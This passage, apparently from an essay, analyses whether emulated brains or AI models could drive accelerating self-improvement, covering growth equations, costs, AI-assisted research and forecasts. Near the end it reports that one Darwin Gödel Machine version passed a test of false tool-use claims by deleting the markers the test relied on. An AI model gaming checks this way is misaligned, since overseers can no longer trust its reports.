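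Hanson also argued that possible people would prefer a short life to none. Shulman answered that people who don't exist cannot take part in the bargain. Even if existence is a benefit, giving it to someone would not entitle a creator to mistreat them, just as it doesn't entitle a parent to mistreat a child. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that factory work and rigid organisations would have scared or offended farmers, yet their descendants adapted within a few centuries. This is a good reason to think that people might come to accept deletion, but it doesn't show that they would be right to accept it.

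Competition would not protect the copies either. Hanson thinks employers would rarely use pain, because they rarely use it on skilled workers today. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, but an emulation may be unable to. Stalin's nuclear scientists did advanced work in fear of execution.

Animals cannot consent. The million-generation fly run described earlier would add up to more than a million years of fly life. A fly may feel nothing, but by Bradley and Saad's standard even a small chance that it feels something would matter, and the chance is surely higher for a mouse. Builders could try leaving out pain, but flies learn partly from punishment, so this might remove some of the learning that selection was meant to improve.

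A team that took these objections seriously could store copies instead of deleting them, let any copy stop when it wished, and test changes in small steps. Storage would be manageable for copies that had diverged only a little, because the team would need to keep only the differences. The team could also limit the number of copies. Going from a million copies to 1,000 would lose only a third of the gain from each round, and going from 1,000 to 10 would lose about half of what is left. A ban on changes likely to cause mental illness would restrict the team much more. It would rule out most of the experiments Shulman describes and leave mainly better teaching, where the gains probably shrink fastest.

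## Whether the process could come to improve itself

Suppose a group of emulated researchers halves the computation that an emulation needs. The same computers can then run twice as many researchers, who may find the next saving sooner. The last step of the proposal depends on this loop, which speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

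Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe such loops with an equation that economists use for technology in general. Let A be the efficiency of the technology, here the number of emulated researchers that a given computer can run, and let R be the total research effort. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If R stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. For growth to accelerate, effort has to rise with the technology. Suppose R rises by s percent whenever A rises by 1 percent. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs − β), which increases only if

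(λ/β) × s > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. When a technology has improved at a steady rate, the return equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. A return of 2 means efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of effort.

The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year. It assumes that λ is 1 and that effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so s is also 1.

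| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With a return of 2, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after 41 months. Some limit would prevent that, but efficiency could still increase greatly before then. With a return of 0.5, emulated researchers would keep making progress, but ever more slowly.

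### What would hold emulations back

For emulations, s would start far below 1. If emulated and human researchers are interchangeable, s is the share of the research effort that emulations supply. One percent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations. Alongside the field's roughly 500 people, they would supply about 4 percent of the effort, so the loop would accelerate only if the return to research were above 26. If each emulation needed a hundredth of the computing power, the same chips could run 2,000 of them. Their share would then be 80 percent, and the return would only have to be above 1.25.

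Research on emulations also needs things that do not become more plentiful when emulations get cheaper.

| Input | Effect of cheaper or faster emulations |
|---|---|
| Thinking | More of it, in proportion |
| Trials of altered emulations | More at once, but a month of learning takes a month unless the emulation runs faster |
| Computer chips | None until factories build more |
| New brain scans | Better planning, but the chemical preparation still takes weeks |
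| Measurements of living neurons | Better planning, but the cells mature no faster |

Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, the effect of an input on total effort equals its share of spending. If half the budget went to scans, microscopes and laboratory measurements, s could be at most 0.5, and the return would have to exceed 2. s could also fall over time, because very cheap thinking adds little when researchers are waiting for a scan.

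Waiting also limits how fast the loop can run. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives into the next system and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but each cycle can multiply the effect by no more than the reproduction number, however much effort researchers add. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a one-year cycle, growth is limited to 50 percent a year. If every new version needed a five-year trial to rule out mental illness that develops slowly, the limit would be about 8 percent a year.

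### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader argument against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this idea needs extraordinary evidence because it assumes that extremely fast growth will last. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. In a famous 1960 model, world population became infinite by 2026, but actual population growth slowed. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt an explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt a few years of acceleration, which could still transform a technology.

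Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold.

The chip figures support acceleration when put into the equation. Transistor counts doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, which makes 4.2. The return to research was therefore about 5 doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Chip progress stayed steady because the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the number of transistors. If research effort had doubled each time transistor counts did, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder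 to find.

Emulations could supply such a workforce, since doubling the computing power doubles the number that can run. This also weakens another of Thorstad's objections, that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. Those gains are in the ability of a single system, whereas the self-improvement loop could continue just by adding more emulations. But the result might be a huge workforce of human-level minds, as in Hanson's emulation economy, rather than the kind of superintelligence Thorstad argues against.

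His remaining objections, about bottlenecks and physical limits, are harder to answer. One process that is hard to speed up can hold back all the others, and emulation research has several. Compression may also reach a limit. If event-driven computation is already in use and a brain's work requires at least Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only a 320-fold saving remains, or a little over eight doublings. If the return is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, researchers would use these up in just over three years. Burtsev finds the same pattern in his model, where rising difficulty eventually overtakes the feedback unless a major discovery moves the limit. Carlsmith's estimate may not be the true minimum, but there is surely some minimum for a model that still works like a particular brain.

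Bostrom suggested that progress could be rapid once the first emulation ran, because engineers could simplify its neurons or copy different people. In his reply, Thorstad accepts that early gains might come quickly but sees no reason to expect them to last, and notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns. Event-driven computation supports Thorstad's view, because a programmer can introduce it only once.

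### What an emulated researcher costs

The earlier figure of $40,000 an hour for one emulated mind assumes about 20,000 H100-class processors, rented at $2 an hour each. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 processors gives a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The table compares this cost with that of other ways to get an hour of research, assuming that a senior human researcher costs $200 an hour and that one running copy of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 processors.

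| Researcher | Processors | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Human | none | $200 |
| Emulation at real-time speed | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times real time | 20,000 | $8,000 |
| AI model | 8–16 | $16–32 |
| Emulation compressed to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8 | $16 |

The emulation costs 200 times as much as the human, or 40 times as much if it could run at five times real time, which is optimistic for this hardware. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the AI model.

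On some tasks, an AI model does much more in an hour than a scientist. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (word fragments), a model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on it would cost $120,000. An emulated expert might do far better on problems that need sustained judgement. But even if each copy of the model did only a hundredth as much useful research as an emulation, 1,250 copies would do 12.5 times as much. If the models and emulations had equal shares of the hardware, the emulations would then supply only about 7 percent of the effort, and the loop that runs through cheaper emulations would be correspondingly weak.

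The price of emulations also prevents a second kind of feedback. A fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes the money that better AI brings in, which companies spend on more chips and data. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour and does $200 worth of work in that time, the revenue won't pay for the computers it already uses, let alone more of them.

The builders would have to compress the emulation 200-fold, to about 100 processors, to match the human's price, and 1,250- to 2,500-fold, to about 8 to 16 processors, to match the AI model's. Carlsmith's estimate would allow this much compression if arithmetic were the only limit, but memory is a more serious obstacle. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, or one bit for every 33 of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. A model that small could not store the brain's wiring, so it would have to be a distilled network that no longer corresponds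 to the brain synapse by synapse.

Cheaper hardware would help with only one of these gaps. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost no more than a human after about 15 years, but AI models would have become cheaper at the same rate. Better software also improves AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

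### AI models that work on AI

AI companies already have a loop of this kind without having copied a brain. Their researchers use AI models to write code and to help with experiments on the next models. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures of how much this helps:

- In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done.
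- Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times.
- Anthropic also reports that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The trend is clearly upward, but none of these figures measures discoveries. The first two are people's own impressions, the third counts lines of code, and the last measures how much OpenAI uses the models rather than how much it gains from them. In the companies' tests, recent models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models solved few complex debugging problems.

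Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, to judge whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent on research have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. At that return, the loop can accelerate by itself only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point must raise effort by about 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised effort by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raises effort by only about half, so progress would slow if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

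This result is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process has grown tenfold a year. If research effort had still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, which the loop would already exceed. But the growth in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests that effort has grown faster, which would imply a lower return. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 percent has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

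Burtsev adds that companies can strengthen one another's loops. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and an improvement at one also boosts research at the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together their number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Far fewer groups work on emulation, so an improvement at one could spread to fewer others.

Developers have also applied variation and selection to AI code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, scores it automatically and builds on the best. It made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. The calculation therefore took up only about 5 percent of training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Cunningham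 and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to test and then has to wait for the rest to improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia published in the same month, comes closer to self-improvement. It is a coding program, built around a language model, that rewrites its own code. The team kept an archive of working versions, including some that were not the best, and used them as parents of new ones. The share of problems it solved on a standard software test rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system improved its tools and working methods, but the underlying language model never changed. The experiment also showed the weakness of selection described earlier. When the team scored versions on whether they falsely claimed to have used a tool, one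 version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

Systems that use language models to improve code avoid most of the difficulties of evolving simulated brains. A computer can often test a piece of code in minutes, while a simulated brain has to live and learn before anyone can score it. A language model can also propose sensible changes to code because it was trained on so much of it, but nobody has a comparable record of useful changes to brains.

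Emulated scientists might still help where AI models are weakest. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that models never acquire good research judgement, in which case the supply of human researchers would limit progress. Copies of an excellent researcher would remove that limit, but at $40,000 an hour, one copy would cost as much as hiring 200 senior people.

### Which is likely to come first

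Past forecasts of human brain simulation have been too optimistic. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in their 2008 roadmap, estimating only when the hardware would be affordable. They estimated that a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough for a human-sized spiking model in 2019, and one fast enough for a detailed electrical model in 2033. The supercomputer El Capitan passed the first of these speeds but cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

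In his Asimov Press essay, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says they depend on success with a brain of under a million neurons. The mouse emulation could come ten years later than this, and the human one 20 to 50 years later. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate that mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone would take 10 to 15 years.

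Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts for general AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

| What would exist | Source of the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain emulation | Schons | late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Machines that outperform people at every task | Large survey of AI researchers | 2047 (median) |
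| General AI | Prediction markets and models based on computing power | 2030s |
| General AI | Some leaders of AI companies | 2027–2030 |

Only the survey's forecast for general AI is as late as Schons's optimistic date for emulation. The survey's median was 13 years earlier than that of a survey from the year before, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. General AI also has no agreed definition. Even so, emulation would arrive first only if Schons's date were right and most of the AI forecasts were badly wrong.

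The first human emulation might not be a scientist either. Schons expects early emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic and lack any one person's memories. Such an emulation would have to learn a science before it could contribute to one, and it could learn only if its builders had solved the problem of plasticity.

People in the field have worried about timing for some years. The programme in the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) includes a talk by Sandberg whose title ends "Too Little, Too Late?" and one by David Dalrymple titled "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines".

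### What could change the order

Emulation could come first if governments halted AI development, or if AI stopped improving before it could do research by itself. A halt would have to last roughly twenty years, even on Schons's optimistic schedule. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each month, it would have an 89 percent chance of lasting one year but only a 9 percent chance of lasting twenty. The halt would also have to allow emulation, but a government that enforced it by restricting large groups of processors would prevent anyone from running a human emulation.

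AI could instead make neuroscience much faster. It might take over all the proofreading of wiring maps, choose better experiments and write better simulation software. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of steps that must be done in order and depends on handling living and preserved tissue.

Even if AI could already do all the intellectual work, a rough estimate is that producing a human emulation would take at least six months, and probably over a year. Neurons need time to mature, and a cautious team would test the whole procedure on mice first. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, each combining the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another. AI's work could bring emulation forward by decades, but emulation would still come after general AI, which would have had that year to improve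 itself.

Knowledge of the brain could also improve AI before any emulation runs. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of brain cells, and convolutional networks, long the standard method for recognising images, were inspired by the visual system. More recent advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owe much less to neuroscience. By one rough estimate, neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of current AI progress, and another $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day.

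That average could be misleading if the brain uses one important idea that AI lacks, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance in any decade that neuroscientists find such an idea first and save AI developers five years. The expected saving would be one year per decade, much more than 3 percent. A fly or mouse model that really learned would be a good place to look for such an idea. But AI companies could use the idea as soon as they understood it, without waiting for a human brain map, so the discovery would probably increase AI's lead over emulation.
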